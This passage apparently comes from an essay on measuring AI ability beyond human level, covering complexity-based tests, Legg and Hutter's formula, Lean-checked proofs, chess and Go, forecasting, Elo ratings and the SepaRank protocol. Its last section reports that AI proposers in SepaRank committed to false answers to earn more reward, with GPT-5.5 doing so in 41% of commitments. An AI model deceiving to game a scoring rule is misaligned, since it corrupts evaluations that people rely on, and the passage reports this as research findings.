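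This filter helps keep errors out of the answer key. If two people produce the same grid, cell by cell, they have almost certainly found the rule that the author had in mind, and a task with a wrong answer or an unintended second rule would probably fail the trial. But the filter also removes every puzzle that only a better reasoner could solve. Different people solved different tasks, so a full score would be higher than almost any individual's. The test still has a ceiling effect, like the Wechsler children's test.

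Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) deliberately set a similar limit in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Ten areas of ability from a leading theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, memory storage, vision and speed, each count for 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics, which covers arithmetic to calculus, but nothing for storing new long-term memories.

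Further progress in mathematics could not raise that 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they want to measure human-level ability, not the combined skills of all experts. This is reasonable for finding weaknesses, which averages tend to hide, but it makes 100% a threshold, and a system well past it cannot score higher.

### Difficulty in hours of human work

METR uses working time as its scale. It collects tasks, mostly in software and research, and times skilled people on them, or estimates the time where nobody has been timed. It then fits a curve to an AI system's chance of success on tasks of different lengths:

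$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the system's time horizon, and β is how steeply the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, that chance is 50%. With a horizon of one hour and β = 1, the system has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one.

Hours have a natural zero, and their ratios are meaningful. A time horizon can also keep rising long after a system has passed people on short tasks. But time is only a rough guide to difficulty, since copying out a telephone directory takes weeks and a brilliant idea may take a minute. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues keep ADeLe's volume scale, which is based on the time a competent person needs, separate from reasoning. A long horizon in software work reflects persistence and few mistakes at least as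 much as depth of thought.

The scale already has too few long tasks. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set, and it estimated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Longer tasks would fix this for a while, but someone has to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each. In principle, the scale ends at tasks that people could never complete, such as finding a proof beyond any human's ability, because those tasks have no human working time to measure.

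### One series, several lawful answers

In a purely mathematical test, the problem itself would determine both the answer and the difficulty. An old objection to number series seems to rule this out, because more than one rule fits a series such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and different rules can give different next terms.

Doubling gives 32. But put some points on the edge of a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the regions inside. One point gives one region, and two, three, four and five points give at most 2, 4, 8 and 16. With six points the maximum is 31. The general rule for n points is

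$$\binom{n}{4} + \binom{n}{2} + 1$$

which is 15 + 15 + 1 for n = 6. The divisors of 496 in order also begin 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31.

In fact any number can come next. The formula

$$2^{n-1} + c\,\frac{(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)}{120}$$

produces the first five terms whatever c is, since one of the brackets is zero each time, and the sixth term is 32 + c. With c = 968, the next number is 1,000. Logic alone does not exclude this answer. It only looks absurd because the rule is needlessly complicated, and this suggests a way out: take the continuation with the simplest rule as correct.

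### Letting the shortest description decide

Kolmogorov complexity, a concept from the theory of computation, is an exact measure of how simple a series is. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the series on a chosen computer. No procedure can compute this length for every series, because a short program may run for a very long time and there is no general way to know whether it will ever finish.

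José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, which he developed in the late 1990s, uses a version by Leonid Levin that also charges for running time:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \left\{ \text{length}(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(p) \right\}$$

A program's score is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes, and a lower score means a better explanation. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 10 + 10 = 20. A 14-bit program that takes 16 steps scores 14 + 4 = 18, so it is the better explanation. A computer can find the minimum by trying programs in order of score, because a program's score rises as it runs and eventually becomes too high to be the minimum.

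Each question in the C-test is a series of letters to continue. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. Another, a, a, z, c, y, e, x, has a complexity of 12. It continues with g, because two series alternate, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other moving forward two letters at a time. He left out series for which a rival explanation was nearly as short but led to a different letter. The difficulty of a question is the length of its best explanation, so neither the correct answer nor the difficulty depends on anyone taking the test. When he gave the test to people, they did worse as the computed complexity rose.

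This comes close to what a test beyond human level would need. Once the computer is chosen, the answer key is objectively correct, and difficulty has no upper limit. But checking the key requires ruling out every program of lower complexity that gives a different continuation, and the number of programs to search roughly doubles with each extra bit. At a complexity of 100, that is about 10^30 programs, too many to check by brute force. Longer series help because fewer short rival programs fit them.

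Series are also a narrow kind of problem. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of under a thousand lines that scored around the human average on several IQ tests, though it could do nothing else. Similarly, a program built only to solve letter series might do well on the C-test.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure that covers every kind of task a computer could set. They summed up many informal definitions as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into

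$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The terms mean the following:

- π is the agent, which chooses an action at each step in view of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a program that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
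- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit halves its weight.

Three environments are enough to show how it works.

| Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.291 | 0.294 |

Agent B earns ten times as much in the most complex environment, yet its total score is only slightly higher. A single environment of 20 bits would have a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight for a good reason. Under Ockham's razor, an intelligent agent should try simple explanations first. But this weighting means that mastery of any particular complex task, such as medicine, adds almost nothing to the score.

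The formula doesn't use human answers, measure scores relative to human performance, or cap them at human level. Hutter had already described an ideal agent, AIXI, which gets the highest possible score by construction. But neither AIXI nor the score is computable, so the formula can't be used as a test, though it defines what a test should approximate.

### A test one can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) showed how to turn the definition into a test that could be run. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable version that accounts for time, as the C-test does, and sampled environments instead of using all of them. They also excluded environments in which an agent cannot recover from one early mistake, since these reveal little about the agent, and balanced the rewards so that random behaviour earns zero on average.

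In the "anytime" test, the environments get more complex when the agent does well and simpler when it does badly. The tester can stop after a minute or a year and still have an estimate of the agent's intelligence, though a longer test gives a better one. In principle, the test suits a slow animal and a very fast machine equally well, and it would keep getting harder for an agent that had outperformed every human.

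Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2011 with about twenty people and a simple learning program. The program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation. Both the people and the program had to discover the pattern as they moved around a handful of connected cells in which one object left rewards and another left penalties.

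The people and the program scored about the same.

The program could only fill in its table, so the result counts against the test, at least in that form. The researchers also took it as a sign that something was missing. The environments were few and small, so intelligence may have been little help in them. People also brought expectations about the world that didn't apply, while the program had none. Randomly chosen simple programs almost never contain other intelligent agents, and dealing with other agents may be a large part of what human minds are good at. The definition itself may also be at fault, because it gives so much weight to simple environments. A better trial would have to vary the complexity much more to tell these explanations apart.

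### The choice of reference machine

Every measure of complexity depends on a chosen computer, or reference machine. On a machine with a built-in instruction for counting regions in a circle, the shortest program that begins 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 might well continue with 31. A standard theorem shows that switching from one machine to another changes all complexities by at most some constant number of bits. This constant hardly matters for a series of a million random letters, but it may be larger than the whole program for a series of five small numbers.

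Legg and Hutter's formula puts most of its weight on the shortest programs, where the choice of machine matters most. Suppose another machine can describe the first environment in the table with one bit instead of two, which raises that environment's weight from 1/4 to 1/2. Agent A's total becomes 0.516 and agent B's becomes 0.444, so A now leads clearly even though neither agent has changed.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, however foolish, there is a reference machine that brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. Such a machine has a very short program for an environment that gives high reward as long as an agent acts exactly as the chosen agent would, and no reward ever again after any deviation. That environment then dominates the sum that determines the score. With a suitable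 machine, even AIXI behaves stupidly, because it starts out assigning a high probability to exploration being disastrous. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

A tester can avoid such a machine by choosing a plain one with a few basic instructions and publishing it before any agent takes the test. Legg and Joel Veness did something like this in 2011 with a tiny programming language. Their estimates ranked the agents in roughly the expected order, with random behaviour last and a practical approximation of AIXI ahead of Q-learning. If several plain machines produce the same ranking, the objection that the test is subjective becomes much weaker.

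But "plain" is a human judgment, and attempts to remove it have failed. Markus Müller (2010) studied what happens when computers imitate one another at random, hoping that the process would identify the machines that others imitate easily as the natural ones. He proved that it never settles on a distribution over machines. So a mathematical test still depends partly on convention, but it replaces thousands of human answers with one choice of machine that everyone can inspect. This is a considerable improvement over a consensus key, because the choice doesn't limit the score of an agent that is right when all people are wrong.

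### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel question the search for a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, much as Legg and Hutter do. But there are countless goals and environments, and they see no way to sort and weight them that isn't arbitrary. A system might have an intelligence of 3.56 under one model and a very different number under another that is about equally plausible.

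Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with failures that few humans would make. For example, image classifiers can mislabel a picture after changes that no person would notice. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack intelligence. Like Sühr and colleagues, they also warn against interpreting a machine's IQ as if it were a person's.

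The scores of Sanghi and Dowe's small program support that warning. The argument about weights is also strong, because changing the weights can reverse a ranking. For example, one system might score 9, 9 and 2 in three areas while another scores 6 in each. The first leads 20 to 18 with equal weights, but the second leads 24 to 22 if the third area counts double.

A system that scored 9 in all three areas would beat both of them under any positive weights. This suggests that one could at least recognise a mind that had passed every human by checking that it was better at every task in a chosen set. Someone has to choose that set, because no agent is better across all possible tasks. Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, since for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does.

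For many purposes, people can choose which tasks to count without being arbitrary. A hospital knows fairly well which tasks matter to it, and a system that outdid every doctor on all of them would be the better diagnostician, even if it couldn't play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they treat general intelligence as relative to the goals and environments of interest. Their objection applies when two systems both surpass every human and each is better than the other at something. The systems' ranking then depends on what one wants them for.

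## Judging answers by proof, play and outcome

A difficulty scale built on human success rates cannot rate a problem that nobody can solve. People may still be able to grade an answer to it, because checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. For example, someone looking for a factor of 9,797 by hand would try the primes in order, and the first 24 would fail before the 25th, 97, worked. Checking that answer takes a single multiplication, 97 × 101.

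The gap grows with the size of the number. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that 2^67 − 1, which has 21 digits, is not prime, but his method gave no factors. Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903, and reportedly said that it had taken him three years of Sundays:

$$2^{67} - 1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

Anyone with pencil and paper can confirm this factorization in an afternoon. Factoring is a verifiable task because an examiner who could never have found the factors can still check that they are correct, regardless of what anyone else answered.

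Computer scientists group such problems in a class called NP. A program can check a proposed solution to an NP problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems have no comparably fast solution method, but nobody has proved it.

### Proofs that a program can check

Most open questions in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, which can't be checked with a quick calculation. A referee has to follow the argument, which may take months. Proof assistants such as Lean remove much of this work. The author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People can therefore accept the theorem without trusting the prover's ability, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

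Writing such a proof can take a lot of work. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the argument filled 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it cites a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

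The kernel also checks a proof only against the statement as typed, which may not match the original question. In Lean, for example, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless translator could turn a deep conjecture about differences into a statement that is false for this trivial reason, and the kernel would accept the disproof. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a real ambiguity from an earlier project, where a program disproved a statement about the density of a set of numbers under one definition of density and proved it under another. The question is still open under a third definition.

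### Smith's test

In *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)* (2006), the mathematician Warren Smith proposed an intelligence test built entirely from verifiable tasks. One program, the problem generator, produces a problem and some secret data that help with marking. A second program, the solution checker, reads the problem, the secret data and the test-taker's answer, and returns a score. For factoring, the generator could pick two large primes, show their product and keep the primes secret. The test-taker gets no instructions and has to work out the task from the scores, so the test doesn't depend on any language.

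Smith's longer paper, *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)* (2006), suggests a test with a Rubik's cube. The generator scrambles the cube with D random moves. A solution that restores it in M moves scores 12D/(1 + M), rounded up, and a wrong one scores zero. After 30 random moves, undoing them all scores 12. But every position can be solved in at most 20 moves, and a test-taker who finds an 18-move solution scores 19. The test-taker can thus beat the solution the tester knows, which is impossible under a consensus key.

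These tests also leave plenty of room for higher scores. Smith proves that if some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, no program that runs in reasonable time can get full marks on every such test.

He insists on quick checks because a tester should be able to justify each score to a sceptic. Peer review does not meet this standard. If two entities are far ahead of the rest, the others may be unable to tell which is better. If six weak entities share the same blind spots, they may give each other high scores and the two strong ones low scores.

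The drawback is that Smith excludes composing a good tune and understanding human language, because people would have to judge the results. For a theory of cosmology or a plan to protect a city from floods, he suggests that the author or a committee state criteria that a program can check. That helps, but whoever picks the criteria decides much of what counts as a good plan, and a plan could meet them all and still fail in a flood.

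A single test of this kind is also as narrow as the C-test's letter series. Smith therefore calls one entity more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well on every test under consideration and better on some. He describes a program that would, in the long run, keep up with any rival on every test, but it searches through all possible programs and would take far too long to be useful.

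### Two bishops against a knight

Games offer the longest record of ability beyond the human level. Smith points out that a tester who can only check whether moves are legal can still run a chess tournament and learn who plays best. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, no referee had to understand its moves to confirm the win.

Programmers have computed the correct result of every chess position with few pieces. One such ending is king and two bishops against king and knight. In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position in which the knight stands diagonally next to a corner with its king beside it. For more than a century, players thought a defender who reached this position could draw, so they considered the ending a draw in general.

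In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, had a computer work backwards through the whole ending:

1. List every legal arrangement of the five pieces, with either side to move.
2. Mark the positions where the side with the bishops has given checkmate or safely captured the knight.
3. Mark each position where that side is to move and at least one move leads to a marked position.
4. Mark each position where the defender is to move and every legal move leads to a marked position.
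5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new position gets a mark.

A marked position is a forced win. Kling and Horwitz's position turned out to be a forced win, as did most of the others, except those where the defender has an immediate tactical escape. Capturing the knight can take 66 moves.

The experts' belief matched their experience because no human attacker could find a plan that long. Their games showed what strong players could do with the bishops, and players mistook this for what the position allowed. An answer key written by experts in 1980 would have listed "draw" as correct, and strong players would have agreed with it more often than weak ones, much as strong students chose the wrong number of faces in the pyramid question.

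A complete database can grade individual moves because it gives the result after each one. A second program can easily audit it without repeating the original search, by checking that every entry is consistent with the entries one move away. By 2012 researchers in Moscow had covered all chess endings with seven pieces, including forced wins of more than 500 moves that no grandmaster can explain.

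Some results still depend on convention. Under the usual rules, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which turns some of the wins with two bishops into draws. Chess officials allowed extra moves in this ending for a time, then went back to 50.

### Move 37

Nobody can build such a database for a full game of Go, which has more possible positions than the observable universe has atoms. In 2006 Smith saw no hope that computers would overtake people at Go in the foreseeable future. Ten years later Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

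On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's. Professionals would normally have thought this gave away too much, and the English-language commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. DeepMind later said the program had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. AlphaGo won the game, and many professionals came to admire the move and study similar ones.

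A panel of experts judging the move when it was played would probably have given it a low score. AlphaGo's win is good evidence that the move was not a blunder, but much weaker evidence that it was the best one available. AlphaGo played about a hundred other moves in that game, and a player can win despite a poor move if the rest are good enough.

The fourth game shows that a move can win without being sound. Lee's move 78 looked brilliant, but it won the game because AlphaGo answered it badly. Players who later analysed the position with stronger programs concluded that a correct reply would have refuted it.

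To judge move 37 on its own, one could have a strong program play both sides of 1,000 games from the position after it, and another 1,000 from the position after the move professionals expected. If the games are close, chance alone would often produce a gap of two or three percentage points between the win rates, so only a gap of about five points would mean much. Even that would only show which move works better between players like this program, without proving that it is the better move.

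Luck matters for whole matches too. AlphaGo beat Lee four games to one, but if two players are equally strong and the games are independent, each has about a 19% chance of winning at least four out of five. Stronger evidence came around the new year of 2017, when a later version won 60 online games against leading professionals without losing any.

### Sixty-eight problems that nobody had solved

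An examiner can set problems that nobody has solved if a program can check the answers. Epoch AI did this first with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of 50 problems for which mathematicians wrote purpose-built checking programs. Unlike the earlier FrontierMath problems, these have no stored answers that could be wrong, but the checkers can still be wrong. As Adamczewski and Bloom recount, Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their checkers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so a system that returns nothing on a problem has not necessarily failed.

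FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, requires Lean proofs instead. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open, looking for ones whose solution would earn a human a paper in a high-level journal. A system may prove or disprove each conjecture, so false conjectures also work as tests. The checking program accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture or its negation, without altered definitions or extra assumptions. People still had to vouch for the statements. Fifty came from an existing public collection, and Bloom reviewed the other 18, which an AI system had translated into Lean.

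Five models got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the attempt cost $405 at OpenAI's actual prices.

They then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Over all attempts together, it resolved five conjectures at least once.

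| Erdős problem | Result | Resolved in | Cost of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 to $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The benchmark run's score of two out of 68 is the one to compare with other models, because all five models worked under the same limits. The score of five out of 68 across all attempts is better evidence of what Astra can do with a larger budget. Problems 548 and 571 also show how much a single run depends on luck, since two of the three attempts at each failed.

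Problem 1 concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős asked whether the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best earlier construction, it was about 0.22 × 2^n. Astra proved that the answer is no, because the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes if n is large enough.

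Since 1931, Erdős had expected the answer to be yes. On problem 74, he and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite graph exists, but Astra proved that it doesn't. Both answers would have counted as wrong under an expert key based on the opinions of the people who posed the questions. Both passed the Lean check, which didn't require Epoch AI's staff or Bloom to know the answers beforehand.

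### What OpenAI released in October

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, along with the announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

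According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of the 372. Anyone can rerun the check on these, which leaves the question of whether the Lean statement means what the manuscript claims. For the others, readers have only the written argument, and OpenAI warned that some of them could contain errors. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an August release of ten results by an early version of Astra, each with a Lean proof. The October release was much larger but less thoroughly checked.

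Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more because of faults in proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expected errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without Lean versions.

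The three withdrawals and 14 revisions among the 722 manuscripts reflect only the problems that readers and OpenAI found in the first days, so they don't establish an error rate of 2%. Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin.

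The best later evidence comes from the Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release, and linked to the Lean proofs. All 68 had been open in August. But OpenAI's model did not work under the limits of $300 and one attempt, so the 17 solutions are not comparable with Astra's two.

The same goes for dividing 372 by 4,000. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, and Sutherland also wants it to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without that list, readers can learn that the model proves hard theorems but not which kinds of problem it fails to solve.

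A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a theorem is proved, but not where the ideas in the proof came from. When OpenAI announced in September that it had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that the company had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denied this.

### Letting events mark the answers

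Forecasting extends this kind of test to questions that have no proof. The forecaster states the probability of an event, and the event later supplies the answer key. A common way of marking is the Brier score,

$$B = (p - x)^2$$

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

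The rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Suppose the best possible estimate of an event is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. One who exaggerates to 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The score doesn't depend on what other forecasters say, so someone who alone sees an event coming gets full credit.

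But on a single question of this kind, the exaggerator beats the better forecaster whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Over 100 independent questions, the better forecaster scores higher about 98% of the time. If the questions depend on each other, as forecasts about one economy often do, reaching that rate takes many more questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs such a contest, ForecastBench, using new questions whose answers no model can have seen. In its October 2025 results, superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records, had an average difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best language model averaged 0.101. The institute extrapolated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, plus or minus about a year. Once a model is ahead, its score can keep falling, but only to a limit set by the randomness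 of the events themselves.

### Slow checks and missing ones

Some answers take a long time to mark even when they come with a proof. OpenAI's agents needed about 88 hours to find their Navier–Stokes solution and 17 more to formalise and check it, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, called it "apparently" solved, and its rules require a long review before it pays. Forecasts can't be marked early at all. A system's predictions for 2050 can't count towards its score for another 24 years, and the system will be obsolete by then.

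Expert marking is expensive as well. In the second round of First Proof, a contest with unpublished research problems, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems. Their reports were more informative than a pass or fail, as Adamczewski and Bloom say, but referees must repeat the work for each new system. Lean makes marking cheap but moves the cost to the test-taker, so the budget may run out before a model can formalise a correct argument it has found.

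All these tests also start from questions someone else posed. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover the right statement than to prove it. A mind far better than ours at choosing questions would gain nothing from that skill on a list of 68 conjectures.

For some tasks, nobody knows how to check the answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, observe that AI training has advanced fastest in mathematics and code, where a program can mark the result. Creative writing and open-ended advice may have several good answers, depending on context, preferences or effects far in the future. Reward models can score such answers, but the scores are only a proxy for what people want. The further a task exceeds experts' abilities,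 the more they need a model's help to find the mistakes.

Some parts of long-range policy advice can be checked against events. If a government asks how to pay for pensions over the next fifty years, it can compare an adviser's forecasts of births and wages with what happens, in some cases soon. The adviser's choice between two pension systems is harder to judge, because the country will live under only one and never see what the other would have done. How much today's workers should give up for people who aren't born yet is an ethical question, and even the best forecaster could still be wrong about it.

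## Comparing systems when no one holds the answers

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) explains why testers are running short of good questions, even in subjects with exact answers. A useful question must be too hard for current models, have a clear right answer, and take a person only a reasonable effort to write. As models improve, writing such questions requires rarer experts, and making an easy question longer often adds ambiguity faster than difficulty.

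Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compare systems without an answer key. The oldest is to let them compete.

### Ratings without a top

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone showed how to build a scale from comparisons alone. His judges only had to say which of two crimes was worse. He assumed that a crime's apparent seriousness varies from one judgement to the next, following a normal curve around its average. The share of judges who put one crime above another then shows how far apart the two averages are. The gap is zero if the judges split evenly, and if 84% call arson worse than smuggling, it is one standard deviation of the difference in apparent seriousness.

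Arpad Elo, a physicist, applied the same idea to chess. In the form now common, a player with rating R_A who meets one with rating R_B has an expected score of

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 1,800 expects 0.76 points per game against one rated 1,600. After the game, each rating moves by a fixed number, say 20, times the difference between the actual and the expected score. The stronger player gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a defeat.

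The formula contains only differences between players' ratings, so the scale has no fixed top. A program that scores ten points for every one the world champion scores against it is rated 400 points above him. A second program that beats the first by the same ratio is rated 800 points above him. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best chess programs have ratings above 3600 on separate lists. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because programs earn their ratings almost entirely against other programs. The game itself may still limit ratings, since nobody can beat a player who never makes a mistake in a drawn position.

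Estimating a rating also requires opponents of similar strength. The version of AlphaGo that won all 60 games against professionals has no finite rating based on those games alone. They show only, with 95% confidence, that it was at least about 500 points stronger than its typical opponent.

Burden (2024) objects in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a comparison can show which of two systems is better without showing how capable either is. He also asks what to make of a chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur. Something close to this happened in Go in 2023, when the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any professional. He used a plan that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. No single rating describes such a player well. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats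 A, no set of ratings can reproduce all three results.

The rules of chess and Go determine who wins, but somebody has to judge which of two plans for a pension system is better. The website Chatbot Arena rates language models by letting visitors vote for the better of two answers, so its ratings measure what visitors prefer.

### Questions that split the field

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, try to do without a judge by having models write questions for one another. The simplest arrangement would be a duel in which each model sets problems for the other, but a model could easily win by cheating. It could ask its opponent to guess the number it is thinking of, or multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. Factoring is a fair task when a neutral examiner picks the primes, as in Smith's test, but not when a contestant does.

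Their protocol, SepaRank, puts each question to several models at once and rewards disagreement among them:

1. One model, the proposer, writes a question with two possible answers, 0 and 1, and commits to one of them without revealing it.
2. Five other models, the solvers, each state how probable it is that the committed answer is 1.
3. The proposer earns more when these probabilities are more widely spread.
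4. Each solver gets a Brier score, the squared error used for forecasts, measured against the committed answer.
5. Every model proposes once per round. SepaRank expresses each model's two results in standard deviations above or below the field's average, averages them, and adds up the rounds.

According to *measuring intelligence beyond human*, a summary of the work, the reward in step 3 is four times the variance of the solvers' reported probabilities. If the solvers report 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.128 and the proposer earns 0.51. If the proposer asks what number it has in mind, a sensible solver reports 0.5, and when all five do that, the variance is zero and the proposer earns nothing.

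Eleven models from five companies played ten 20-round games with each of two kinds of question. In one kind, the proposer wrote a short computer program and committed to an answer for its output, which the solvers had to predict. In the other, it wrote a question in English, such as whether France shares a land border with Brazil (it does, in French Guiana). GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top places with both kinds, and GPT-4o-mini came last. GPT-4o-mini favored the wrong answer 40% of the time but remained confident. Its average loss was 0.388, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

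The models' SepaRank scores had a correlation of 0.94 with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks, a good result for a method that uses no human answers. But models ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5 are easy to rank, and with only 11 of them, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.98. The benchmarks also use human answer keys, so the comparison can't show whether SepaRank would still correctly rank models too capable for those benchmarks to measure.

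### Knowing the answer or knowing the rival

The solvers' scores depend on the answer the proposer committed to, whether or not it is true. In the games with programs, 87% of commitments matched what the program returned. The false ones earned 2.4 times the reward of the true ones, perhaps because some solvers worked out the program's output while others expected a trick.

GPT-5.5 scored highest and was the least honest proposer. It alternated between true and false commitments on the same type of puzzle, and 41% of its commitments were false, according to the summary. Claude Opus 4.8 was honest 97.5% of the time and included explanatory comments in 92% of its programs. This helped the solvers agree, so Opus earned little as a proposer and ranked lower than expected.

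In another experiment, the solvers could reason at length and see who had written each question. One model, playing as "Erin", asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no" as the answer. A solver that answered "yes" with 99% confidence would have a loss of 0.98, almost the worst possible. Qwen 3.7-Max remembered Erin's false answer and gave 50% on a later question from her. Another player, "Dave", repeatedly asked whether the current year was 2025 and committed to "yes", but had also committed to "yes" for 2026. Kimi K2.7 gave "yes" 100% based on Dave's habits, regardless of the actual date.

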